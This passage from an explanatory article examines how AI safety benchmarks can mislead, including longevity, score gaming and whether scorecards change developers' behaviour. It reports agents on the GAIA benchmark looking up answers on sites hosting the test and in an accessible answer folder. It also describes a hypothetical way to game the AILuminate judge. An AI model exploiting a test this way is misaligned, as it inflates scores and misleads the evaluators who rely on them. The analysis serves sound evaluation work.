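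The scores are expert judgments, and five reviewers who rated BBQ separately agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement). AILuminate, which ranked first, is one of three rated benchmarks that share an author with BenchRisk. A low score doesn't prove that a benchmark's results are wrong. Most benchmarks do badly on longevity because academic researchers publish their prompts so others can check the work, which also lets developers train on them.

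BenchRisk also covers how publishers present results. One failure mode is reporting scores without their uncertainty, and many of the benchmarks earned some credit for avoiding it. Only AILuminate earned credit for studying how potential users would interpret its results.

### When a score becomes a target

A developer can improve a score without making its model safer. McGregor and colleagues explain that a developer with access to the judge for the AILuminate benchmark could run it on every answer and block any it marked unsafe. The system would get a perfect score, but users would still see every unsafe answer that the judge wrongly marked safe. MLCommons keeps the judge private for this reason.

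That example is hypothetical, but the Princeton team found real cases of agents exploiting a test. On the GAIA benchmark, agents often went straight to websites that hosted copies of the test and looked up the answers. The correct answers were also in a folder that the agents could open. The team has since closed both routes. These cases show that an evaluator can report inflated scores even when nobody intends to cheat, but GAIA tests capability, so they aren't evidence that a company has deliberately gamed a published safety score.

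Fresh prompts can reveal some of this. Suppose Larch scores 94 on the 200 published biological-misuse prompts and 81 on 200 new ones. The 13-point gap has an interval of about 7 to 19, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The new prompts might be harder, though. To check, the evaluator can run both sets on an older model that finished training before the first set was published. If that model scores about the same on both, Larch's developer has probably trained on the published prompts or on something very like them.

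Defenders of scorecards reply that even an imperfect published score changes how companies behave, which is plausible, but the evidence here is limited. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration and safety had improved noticeably in recent models while consistency had hardly improved, and suggest that developers were deliberately working on the first two. This would fit the idea that companies improve what they measure, but most of the models came out before the Princeton team published its scores, so the scores can't have caused the improvements in those models. As evidence against the defenders' claim, four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index didn't answer its survey, although the index is meant to put pressure on them.

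The Institute could test its own influence by choosing some safety practices that it grades and some similar ones that it doesn't, then recording how many companies adopt each over two years. If companies adopted the graded practices much faster, the defenders would have a strong argument.

Even then, the argument would support publishing scores but wouldn't justify publishing only a total. Larch's developer can't tell from a 79 what it should fix. Defenders are right that a newspaper won't print a matrix of results, but "Larch fails on deception" is as short as "Larch ranks first" and puts pressure on the developer to fix that specific problem.
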